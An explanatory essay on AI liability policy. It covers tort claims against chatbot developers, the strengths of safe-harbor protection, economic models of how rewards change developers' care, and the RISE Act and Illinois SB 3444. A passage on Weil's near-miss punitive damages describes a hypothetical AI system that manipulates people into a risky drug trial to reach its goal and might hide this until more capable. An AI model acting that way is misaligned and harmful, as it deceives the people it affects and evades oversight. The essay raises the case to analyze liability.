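# Safe harbors and other rewards for AI developers who meet safety standards

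## What is a safe harbor, and what other rewards can be offered for safer AI?

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a party from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. In AI policy, the party is usually a developer and the conditions are safety measures. For example, a company that tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results might gain a defense against some lawsuits. Safe harbors are one way for governments to reward developers for meeting a safety standard, alongside or instead of requiring them to meet it. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarizes a panel discussion, lists safe harbors among six tools for reconciling innovation with public safety. Another is the regulatory sandbox, a time-limited trial in which a firm operates under supervision with some rules waived, relaxed or clarified.

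The possible rewards fall into four groups. Legal protection, which includes safe harbors, reduces what a developer can lose in court or to a regulator. Through public purchasing, an agency that buys AI services can favor suppliers that meet a standard, or buy only from them. A government can also share computing power and data, which are expensive inputs for training models, with developers that accept safety conditions. The fourth group is supervised relief from rules, usually in a sandbox. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes sandboxes as related to safe harbors, because they let companies and regulators learn about a system's risks without exposing the companies to the usual regulatory danger.

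These families of rewards differ in who bears the burden. Taxpayers pay for a purchasing preference or a grant of computing time. A sandbox shifts some risk onto people who use the product during the trial. A legal protection costs the treasury almost nothing, because the loss falls on the people who would otherwise have collected damages.

"Safe harbor" also refers to a separate proposal to protect outside researchers. People who test a model for flaws may break the developer's terms of use, and they risk losing their accounts or being sued. A safe harbor for researchers would protect good-faith testers from these penalties, whereas one for developers protects them from claims by people their products have injured. Only a small minority of those who sent comments to NTIA mentioned safe harbors. A number of commenters wanted protection for researchers, and perhaps for some auditors, while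 some doubted that AI companies should have any for harms their systems cause. Support for protecting researchers is therefore not evidence of support for protecting developers.

Every reward has to be tied to a standard. One option is a management framework, which describes how a company should organize its work on risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary one in 2023, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). It has four parts: govern (assign responsibility for risk), map (identify the setting and the possible harms), measure (assess those harms) and manage (decide what to do about them). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for a similar system of policies, risk assessments and internal audits, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. A company could satisfy either and still release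 a dangerous model, since neither limits what a model may do.

A code of practice addresses particular hazards more directly. The EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI lists measures that developers can sign up to in order to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A safety framework is a developer's own published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. California and New York have enacted statutes that require such frameworks (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The remaining option is a measured test result, such as how often skilled attackers get a model past its safeguards in a fixed number of attempts. Only a test result directly measures how the model behaves, though its value depends on the quality of the test.

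### How an injured person sues a developer

Legal protection is the hardest of the four families to understand, because its value depends on what would happen without it. An invented case will help. Ann Doyle wants to stop taking a sedative and asks a chatbot for a schedule. The chatbot proposes one that is far too fast. She follows it, has a seizure and suffers a brain injury that costs her $5 million in care and lost earnings. (A real suit is not far from this one. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents blame her death on a schedule, designed by ChatGPT, for tapering off her anti-seizure medication.)

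Doyle would sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made state law on compensation for injuries. Her most secure claim is negligence, or liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Doyle must show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered harm. The plaintiff has the burden of proving each element, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*. The usual test for breach is what a reasonable and prudent person would have done in the same circumstances.

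Doyle should be able to establish duty easily, because the law imposes a general duty to avoid causing physical injury. If the chatbot had merely cost her money or caused her distress, she might have had no claim, because negligence law recognizes a duty to avoid those harms only in narrow situations. Duty can also be disputed when a third person causes the injury. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

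Causation is harder to prove, because Doyle must show both that the chatbot's answer caused her seizure and that the developer's carelessness caused the answer. If she complains that the company skipped a round of safety tests, she has to show that the tests would have led it to fix the problem or hold the model back. The link between carelessness and the answer is difficult to prove because AI models are opaque, which is why some scholars want strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. They did so in cases about missing warnings, where a plaintiff can rarely prove that she would have heeded a warning if she had received one.

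A second route is product liability, which requires Doyle to show that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect injured her. Lawyers often call this strict liability, meaning liability whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, but the label is only partly right. Under one test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, make this argument about ChatGPT. Another test weighs the risks of a design against its usefulness, which comes close to asking whether the designer was careful. Hyperdimensional's essay *How Should AI Liability Work?* traces the shift toward this second test to 1998, when the American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars whose summaries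 of the law many courts follow, adopted it for design defects.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that it is. The parties in that case and four related ones then agreed to settle, and Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly decided the question for software in general. Product liability also covers only things that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover harm from a stolen model or one that the developer used only internally.

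The purest form of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. If a court put AI development in this category, a plaintiff would have to prove only causation and harm. Courts are unlikely to do so, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), because they are reluctant to add activities to the category and typically refuse to apply it to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession.

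All of this could change quickly. In October 2026 the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. A court that agreed would probably dismiss most of these claims, including those for negligence.

### What compliance is worth without a safe harbor

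If the developer in Doyle's case had followed every recognized standard, that would help its defense under ordinary law but would not decide the case. The classic authority for this rule is a case about two tugboats.

In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges north along the Atlantic coast when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Radio stations broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. Four other tows, whose captains were influenced by the morning forecast, had already taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The evening forecast was worse, but neither the *Montrose* nor the *T.J. Hooper* received it because their captains' own radios were not working and the tugs' owner had not supplied any. Only one company on the coast routinely equipped its tugs with radios.

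Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, held the tugs liable anyway. A receiving set cost little and was reasonably reliable, and he thought that an entire trade might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." In his view, common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but courts decide what prudence requires. The case did not need so broad a principle, since some tugs had radios and some did not, and Hand found no settled custom. The opinion also contains a good example of proof of causation. The captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like the evening one.

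Modern negligence law gives more weight to breaking a safety statute than to complying with one. Someone who breaks a safety statute is usually negligent for that reason alone, though the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) allows a few excuses, including a reasonable attempt to comply. Departing from an industry custom is only some evidence of negligence. *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018) explains that complying with a statute or custom is relevant to whether the defendant took care, but not decisive. "Custom" here includes standards from private bodies and recommendations from government agencies, so it is broad enough to cover ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework.

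Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. That seems right, but the standards mostly count against developers. Ignoring a widely used framework gives the plaintiff an argument, while following it earns the developer only modest credit with the jury. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe regulatory requirements similarly. Courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise, as it would by creating a safe harbor for developers.

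### Five strengths of protection

In Doyle's case, the developer also holds a certificate showing that it met a recognized safety standard. But before release, someone at the company warned in an internal email that nobody had tested the chatbot's answers about drug doses. How much the certificate and the email matter depends on the protection that the legislature has attached to the standard. The five main options follow in rough order of strength.

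The weakest option is to treat compliance as evidence of care. This is already the ordinary rule, so a statute that offered only this would give most developers nothing new. Doyle must still prove every element of negligence, and the jury weighs the certificate against the email. New Mexico's model jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, is typical: compliance with industry or government standards is evidence of ordinary care, "but it is not conclusive."

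A rebuttable presumption is something a court takes as true until the other side disproves it. Once the developer proves that it met the standard, the court presumes that its care was reasonable. This helps the developer less than it sounds, because Doyle had to prove carelessness anyway. How much it helps depends largely on how strong her rebuttal must be. If any solid evidence is enough, the email removes the presumption, and Doyle has the same burden she would have had without it. If the statute demands "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter test than more likely than not, one email may not be enough. A presumption could also stop a jury from inferring carelessness from a plainly flawed answer alone, an inference that Ramakrishnan recommends allowing.

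With an affirmative defense, the developer must prove that it met each condition in the statute. If it succeeds, Doyle loses, even if the email convinces everyone that the company was careless. Her lawyers would therefore stop arguing about care and challenge the certificate instead, perhaps by arguing that it had expired or covered an earlier version of the model. The email matters only if it bears on one of the conditions, such as a requirement to act on known risks.

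A damages cap lets Doyle bring her claim but limits what she can collect. If she proves $5 million in damages and the cap is $1 million, she bears the other $4 million herself. The best-known American example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. Kierans and colleagues point out that such a cap does not limit the actual damage. If the conditions were identical, a developer would prefer the affirmative defense, because it would then pay nothing. A cap protects the developer more when it comes automatically with a license or an insurance policy, because the company keeps it even after losing the argument about its conduct. The cap is worth most to the company in a catastrophe.

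Immunity completely bars a type of claim against a party that qualifies. Once the developer shows that it qualifies, the judge dismisses the suit, usually before Doyle can demand the company's internal records. She recovers nothing, and the email may never come to light. Whether her suit can proceed then depends largely on the statute's exceptions. If the statute withholds immunity for reckless conduct, Doyle has to allege recklessness at the outset, without the document that might support it.

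The scope of the protection matters as much as its strength. Doyle's lawyers would probably plead both negligence and product defect, and even a complete bar on negligence claims would not stop the defect claim.

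## When would a reward make a developer more careful, and when less?

Whether a safe harbor makes a developer more careful depends on how careful the developer would have been anyway. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the related question of how lawsuits and safety rules affect the precautions that companies take. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) provides a useful model for judging safe harbors.

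In this model, a party spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower the chance of an accident, p(x), although each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

The party itself minimizes only what it expects to pay:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the victim sues, y is the value of the party's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If every victim sues and the party can pay in full, the two expressions are the same, and the party chooses the level of care that is best for society. Otherwise it leaves part of the harm out of its calculation and takes too little care. Shavell points out that even a large firm may be able to cause more harm than it can pay for, and that victims may not sue if the harm is hard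 to trace or each of them loses only a little. Both could easily happen with AI. For example, a scam run with a chatbot's help might cost ten thousand people a few hundred dollars each.

A regulator could require a certain level of care instead. But it does not know how dangerous each party is, so it must set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell's solution is usually to combine regulation with liability, so that everyone must meet a minimum standard and anyone who causes harm is still liable for it. The more dangerous parties then do more than the minimum because they fear being sued, and the regulator can set the minimum lower than if it were the only safeguard.

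In his numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the party. Without liability, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. If each has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70, and it affects only those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If each has $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, liability is too weak to add anything, so the best standard is again $86.12.

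A safe harbor breaks up this combination because it removes liability from developers that meet the standard. A legislature should therefore be wary of making a standard written as a minimum the condition for protection. The drafters may have set the minimum low because they expected liability to give developers a reason to take further care.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause an accident costing 500 (all amounts in this example are in millions of dollars). It can spend 0, 5 or 12 on care, which makes the chance of an accident 10%, 4% or 2%. The law imposes strict liability, so the developer owes damages however careful it was, and every victim sues. The table compares a developer that could pay the full 500 with one that has only 60 to lose.

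| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Expected cost to a developer that can pay in full | Expected cost to a developer with 60 to lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| 5 | 4% | 20 | 25 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 2% | 10 | 22 | 13.2 |

The richer developer spends 12, because that brings its total cost to 22, the lowest it can reach. This is also the lowest total for society, since the developer pays for all the harm. The poorer developer spends nothing, because spending 5 would reduce its expected damages by only 3.6, from 6 to 2.4. The total cost to society is then 50, most of which falls on the victims.

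Now the legislature offers full protection to any developer that spends at least 5. The richer developer cuts its spending from 12 to 5, because the other 7 no longer saves it anything. Its own cost falls from 22 to 5, but the cost to society rises from 22 to 25. The poorer developer becomes more careful, because spending 5 lets it escape damages that it expected to cost 6. The cost to society falls from 50 to 25.

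With one developer of each kind, this reduces the combined cost to society from 72 to 50. With nine rich developers for each poor one, it would raise the combined cost. In both cases, requiring each developer to spend at least 5, while leaving liability in place, would do better. The poorer developer would spend 5 and the richer one would still spend 12, so the combined cost with one of each would be 47.

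The legislature might try to solve the problem by raising the standard to 12. The richer developer would join and spend 12, as before, but its victims would lose 10 in expected compensation. The poorer developer would stay out, because it would not pay 12 to avoid damages of 6.

That 6 is the most the poorer developer would pay for even complete protection, because a safe harbor is worth only as much as the threat it removes (including legal fees, which the example ignores). Other rewards do not have this limit. Spending 12 instead of nothing raises the poorer developer's expected cost by 7.2, so a government contract that brought it a profit of 8, on condition that it spent the 12, would be enough to persuade it. The developer would also remain liable for any harm it caused. But the richer developer could claim the same contract for care it was already taking.

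Protection also removes the reason to adopt better methods. Suppose a new test costs another 2 and lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. A developer that bears all the harm would use it, because its total would fall from 22 to 19, but a developer with a safe harbor at 12 would not. Likewise, a safe harbor for tugs with the usual equipment would have protected the owner in the tugboat case. The faster safety methods improve, the sooner a fixed standard encourages developers to keep using outdated ones.

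### Who joins

When the standard is 12, the only developer that joins is the one that already complied, so the scheme changes nobody's conduct. An evaluator who compared members with non-members might still credit the scheme with the difference between them, because the member spent 12 on care and the others spent nothing.

Any voluntary scheme risks letting careful developers relax or failing to attract careless ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies, which would hold them to a heightened standard of care. In exchange, developers would gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. A heightened standard makes careful developers less likely to relax, but it also makes joining less attractive to careless ones. A low standard would attract more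 careless developers but give careful ones more room to relax. A single standard can avoid both problems only if developers are fairly similar or the reward is large.

### When nobody knows what the law requires

Strict liability keeps the arithmetic simple, but an injured person's most secure claim is negligence. If everyone knew that reasonable care meant spending 12, the richer developer would spend exactly 12 and owe nothing after an accident. So a negligence rule with a known standard already works much like a safe harbor. But nobody knows in advance what a court will consider reasonable for an AI model.

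This uncertainty has two opposite effects, according to Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. A careless company may escape liability, which makes care less worthwhile. But every extra precaution also lowers the chance that a court will find the company negligent and make it pay for the whole accident, which can make care more worthwhile than it should be. Calfee and Craswell let x stand for how risky the company's conduct is, L(x) for the expected harm and F(x) for the chance that a court finds the conduct too risky. Starting from the level of risk that is best for society, the company will want to take more risk if

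(1 − F) · L′ > F′ · L

and less risk if the inequality is reversed. L′ and F′ are the amounts by which the expected harm and the chance of liability rise when the conduct becomes slightly riskier. Either side can be larger, even if courts set the right standard on average.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that companies take too little care when they are very unsure what courts will require, but too much when they are only slightly unsure, because a little more spending then makes them almost safe from liability. They used car accidents as an example of slight uncertainty and genetic engineering, a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and AI is surely closer to genetic engineering.

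The worked example can show both errors. Suppose a negligence rule applies, and the richer developer can also choose to spend 16, which lowers the chance of an accident only to 1.8%. Spending that much is wasteful because the total cost to society would be 25. Suppose also that a developer that spends 12 has a 50% chance of losing in court.

- If courts are very unpredictable, the chance of losing might be 60% for a developer that spends nothing, 55% for one that spends 5 and 45% for one that spends 16. The developer spends 5, and its expected cost is 16.
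- If courts are fairly predictable, the chances might be 100%, 95% and 5%. The developer spends 16, and its expected cost is 16.45.

A safe harbor at 12 corrects both errors. Spending 12 with protection costs the developer less than spending 5 or 16 without it, so a developer at 5 moves up and one at 16 moves down. In both cases the cost to society falls from 25 to 22. By contrast, Kolstad and colleagues find that adding a minimum requirement to a negligence rule always increases care, which helps if companies are too lax but does harm if they are already too cautious. The safe harbor's advantage depends on setting the standard at the right amount, which here is 12. If the standard were 5, a developer that had been spending 16 would fall well below the best level.

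Companies value certainty for its own sake. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favorable rules if they are clear. When courts are very unpredictable, the developer in the example would accept any clear standard that cost it less than 16, although it currently spends only 5. The best economic argument for a safe harbor in AI is that the law is unusually uncertain, so a legislature that offers certainty can ask for a lot of care in return.

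### Can AI companies pay for the harm they might cause?

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it might owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that such companies take less care. To see whether AI developers are judgment-proof, Trout asked if they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, as each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they might have been able to raise the money from investors, unless the accident scared investors away. These judgments rest on the companies' finances in mid-2025, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues were growing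 fast.

The effect of a reward also depends on the size of the accident. A company that could easily pay $500 million could not pay several trillion, so it may resemble the richer developer for ordinary accidents and the poorer one for catastrophes. A safe harbor that covers both could make the company less careful about ordinary accidents without making it much more careful about catastrophes.

Trout adds a complication from the economist Randolph Beard. If an accident bankrupts a company, the money it spent on care would otherwise have gone to the victims, so the company doesn't bear the full cost of care. The effect is small in the worked example. After spending 5, the poorer developer has only 55 left to lose, so its expected cost is 7.2 rather than 7.4, and it still prefers to spend nothing. The effect matters even less when accidents are very unlikely.

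A damages cap can put a rich company in the position of a poor one. If the law capped damages at 60 for everyone, the richer developer would face the costs in the last column of the table and would spend nothing on care. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, answers that a company's solvency already limits what it can pay. That is a good answer when the cap is close to the company's total assets, but not when it is far below them. The result changes if developers have to earn the cap, as Kierans and colleagues suggest when they describe caps as a way to encourage rigorous safety standards. If a cap of 60 were available only to developers that spend at least 5 on care, either developer would face costs of 7.4 by spending 5. The richer one would choose to spend that amount, and the poorer one would still spend nothing.

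Customers may abandon an unsafe product, which gives developers a reason to take care even without lawsuits. Outsiders who are harmed usually have no business to withdraw, so Trout expects liability to matter more for accidents that injure third parties. Protecting developers from claims by outsiders is therefore riskier than protecting them from claims by customers. Companies racing for market share may also neglect safety whatever the courts do, and much of the benefit of safety research goes to competitors.

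*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks. A supplier that expects no lawsuits may invest too little in safety because the businesses and their customers keep part of the benefit. A mandatory minimum makes the AI model safer but reduces profits, and a strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. This is an argument for rewards such as purchasing preferences, which could make up some of the lost profit. It doesn't support a safe harbor, because a supplier that expects no lawsuits would gain nothing from one.

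### Catastrophes and the case for stronger liability

Liability works worst for the largest accidents. Once the harm exceeds what a company and its insurers can pay, the company has no financial reason to care if the harm doubles. After human extinction, nobody could sue. Since the threat of liability is weak for such harms, a safe harbor from it would give up little deterrence, but developers would also do little to earn it.

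Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to make liability stronger instead. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. His main remedies are strict liability and a new kind of punitive damages.

The argument for strict liability begins with how little courts examine in a negligence case. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. A court would likewise ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. Weil adds in *Your AI Breaks It?* that best practices may not be good enough, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Sometimes the responsible course is to hold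 a model back until methods improve. This is also a serious objection to safe harbors, because a developer could meet every condition and gain protection for a release that its own engineers expected to go wrong.

Weil also thinks that developers understand their models far better than regulators do, and that they will use this knowledge if they have to pay for the harm their models cause. He expects liability to delay only releases whose risks come close to their benefits, because when a model's benefits greatly exceed its risks, the developer and its customers can afford to cover the damages. This assumes that developers can charge for most of the good they do. If many benefits go to people who never pay for them, full liability will also prevent some worthwhile releases. Trout cites such unpaid benefits as a reason to keep developers' insurance affordable.

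The second remedy applies to near misses. Weil imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a dangerous drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. They can sue, and the company can afford to compensate them. But the case also shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked, so that the company would pay for part of that risk while it still had the money.

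This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $20 billion, the limit is $20 trillion. With only 10 near misses for each catastrophe, the limit falls to $200 billion. An accident that killed a million people, at $10 million in damages for each death, would cost $10 trillion, which punitive damages could fully account for only in the first case.

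Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would base the damages largely on how closely the near misses are linked to catastrophe, so that a company paid most for the kinds of harm whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. Courts would have to estimate that link, and they may not be able to. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that harms with a known link to catastrophe may be hard to find, and that awards based on them would send developers a weak and confusing signal. He adds that such a novel use of punitive damages might violate the constitutional right to due process.

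Another problem arises if a legislature adopts only half of Weil's plan, because its two remedies, strict liability and multiplied damages, depend on each other. Calfee and Craswell show that multiplying damages under a vague negligence standard can push companies to take too much care. Strict liability avoids this because a company cannot escape it by adding one more precaution.

Van der Merwe and colleagues expect tort law to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) rejects that view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, though he accepts that liability has limits, such as doing little to fund safety research that benefits everyone and not easily reaching harms with long and complicated causes. He was due to present the same basic framework in a talk at Harvard in February 2026 (Harvard, 2026), along with a liability insurance requirement that grows with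 a model's dangerous capabilities.

Stronger liability can make a safe harbor more effective, up to a point. With 60 to lose, the poorer developer in the worked example ignores a safe harbor set at 12. If the law raised its stake to 200, perhaps by requiring insurance priced according to its care, it would spend 5 without protection, at an expected cost of 13, so it would accept the safe harbor and spend 12 instead. If its stake rose to the full 500, it would spend 12 even without a safe harbor. Protection is therefore most useful in the middle of this range, where developers stand to lose enough from lawsuits to want it but not enough to take proper care without it.

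## Should publishing safety documents protect a developer from lawsuits?

In the worked example, developers earned protection by spending a set amount on care. A court can't easily observe how careful a company has been, but it can easily check whether the company has published a document. Two American bills, neither of which has become law, would offer protection mainly in exchange for disclosure. The RISE Act, in Congress, would cover mistakes an AI product makes while a professional is using it, and Senate Bill 3444, in Illinois, would cover catastrophes.

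### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would give a developer immunity from civil liability for errors its product makes when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional is someone with specialized training and a license, such as a doctor or lawyer, who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment. "Developer" includes a company that sells another company's model under its own brand.

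The bill would not affect Ann Doyle's case, because she asked the chatbot about her sedative herself. If her doctor had asked it for the schedule and passed the answer on to her, her claim against the developer would depend on what the developer had published.

Before deploying the product, the developer must publish two documents and then maintain them. A model card describes the training data, the developer's tests and their results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards against errors. A model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include the hidden prompt that the model receives before a user types anything, any guiding "constitution" that the developer used in training, and its guidance to the people who rated the model's answers. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations,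 known failures and suitable uses.

The RISE Act would require a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, so a thin card would be enough if every developer published one. This would largely let AI developers set their own standard of disclosure, whereas Hand refused to let the tugboat trade decide what counted as reasonable care. The requirement also covers only how well the card describes the product, so a developer could qualify with an excellent card reporting that its chatbot gets one dose in five wrong.

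The developer may redact the model specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the drafting, tentatively endorsed the bill. But Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's policy lead, worried that companies would redact too much, and wanted them to explain how each redaction serves the public interest. The bill doesn't assign any agency to review the justifications, so a developer would probably have to defend them only if an injured client challenged its immunity in court.

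Kokotajlo also thought the deadline for updates might be too long in a crisis. A developer must update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. Under the RISE Act's text, a developer that misses the deadline loses immunity only if the missing update causes harm after the deadline, although VentureBeat reported that missing the deadline is enough to lose protection.

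Suppose the developer learns on March 1 that its chatbot confuses two sedatives. If Doyle's doctor relies on the chatbot on March 20 and Doyle is injured that week, the developer probably keeps its immunity, unless its silence was reckless. If the doctor relies on it on April 10 and the developer still hasn't published an update, Doyle must show that an update would have prevented her injury. She would need evidence like the tugboat captain's testimony that he would have taken shelter if he had received a forecast. She might have a simpler argument, because the bill separately requires developers to maintain the documents "continuously," and a court could decide that any lapse disqualifies the developer from immunity.

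The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. Clients could also still bring state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation, and claims about use outside professional work. The bill would override their other state-law claims, including those for negligence or a defective product. Its definition of "error" includes false or incomplete answers that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so the immunity would cover the mistakes for which negligence law is most likely to hold a developer responsible.

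Doyle could still sue her doctor. When announcing the bill, the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025) emphasized that professionals would keep their legal duty to check an AI system's output and stand behind their advice. Lummis said that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI." But a malpractice claim normally requires proof that the doctor was careless. If a careful doctor would have accepted the schedule, Doyle would lose that claim too and recover nothing, even if the developer had been careless.

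Congress has shown little interest in the bill. The American Institute of Physics' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still placed it in the Senate Commerce Committee and recorded no hearings or amendments. Its planned effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

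### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, in February 2026. It concerned "critical harm," meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come about either because the model caused or materially enabled it through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a hacker directed a model throughout an attack that cost $2 billion, the victims could still sue the developer under ordinary law.

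The bill applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, or with computing that cost more than $100 million. These developers probably include OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Wired reporting summarized by PPC Land (2026). Such a developer would owe nothing for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The report would summarize the developer's test results and what it had done about the risks.

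A developer would therefore have faced liability for a large accident but not for a slightly larger one. Suppose courts award $10 million for each death. A developer that carelessly enabled a chemical attack would owe $990 million if 99 people died and nobody else was seriously hurt, but nothing if 100 died.

Lawsuits do little to deter catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, but the bill's protection also covered smaller ones. It began at about $1 billion in damage, far below the $20 billion that Trout thought the richest developers could clearly pay. For accidents between those amounts, the threat of having to compensate victims gives those developers a strong reason to take care, and the bill would have removed that threat.

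### What the protocol had to contain

The protocol had to give a high-level summary of seven topics:

- tests for foreseeable critical harms;
- the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, and its possible responses;
- safeguards, and how the developer judges whether they work;
- any use of outside assessors;
- cybersecurity, including protection of unreleased models from theft;
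- monitoring after release;
- how the developer decides that a model needs further assessment.

SB 3444 set no minimum quality for any of these. The developer chose its own tests and thresholds. It had to disclose "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could comply by saying it would use none. For each threshold, it only had to summarize the "potential actions" it "may take." A developer could follow such a protocol, find that its model had crossed a threshold, and release the model anyway. The bill didn't require anyone to approve the protocol or check that the developer had followed it.

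The redaction rules were also looser than the RISE Act's. A developer could redact both documents as necessary to protect security, trade secrets or "proprietary information," even if the redacted information was about safety, and did not have to explain why.

A developer did not need to publish new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in abilities or risks between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. This makes sense for minor updates, since repeating every test would waste money. But the developer would make this judgment itself, before running the tests that might reveal a difference. A court could find the judgment unreasonable, but only after a catastrophe.

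A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify in two other ways. It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article on codes of practice. Or it could sign an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing, including assessments of cyber and biological risks. The agreement had to let the government release information about its evaluations of public models, but the models did not have to pass the tests. The developer then had to certify to the Illinois attorney general that it had signed the agreement. A false certification would violate the Illinois act, which specified no penalty.

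The EU route was more demanding because the developer would accept obligations that someone else had written. Under either route, the bill would have treated the developer as having complied with the whole subsection setting out the conditions for protection. That subsection also contained the exception for intentional and reckless harm, so a developer might have argued that signing an agreement protected it from claims of recklessness. A court would probably have rejected this argument, but better drafting would have ruled it out.

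Developers could also have qualified for immunity in Illinois by complying with another state's similar framework. If a court considered the California and New York laws on safety frameworks similar enough, the largest developers could have gained immunity for work those states required anyway.

Finally, the act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Developers would then lose the act's protection, even if the federal rules offered none. The bill did not specify what would happen to lawsuits over earlier harms.

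### A careless release under SB 3444

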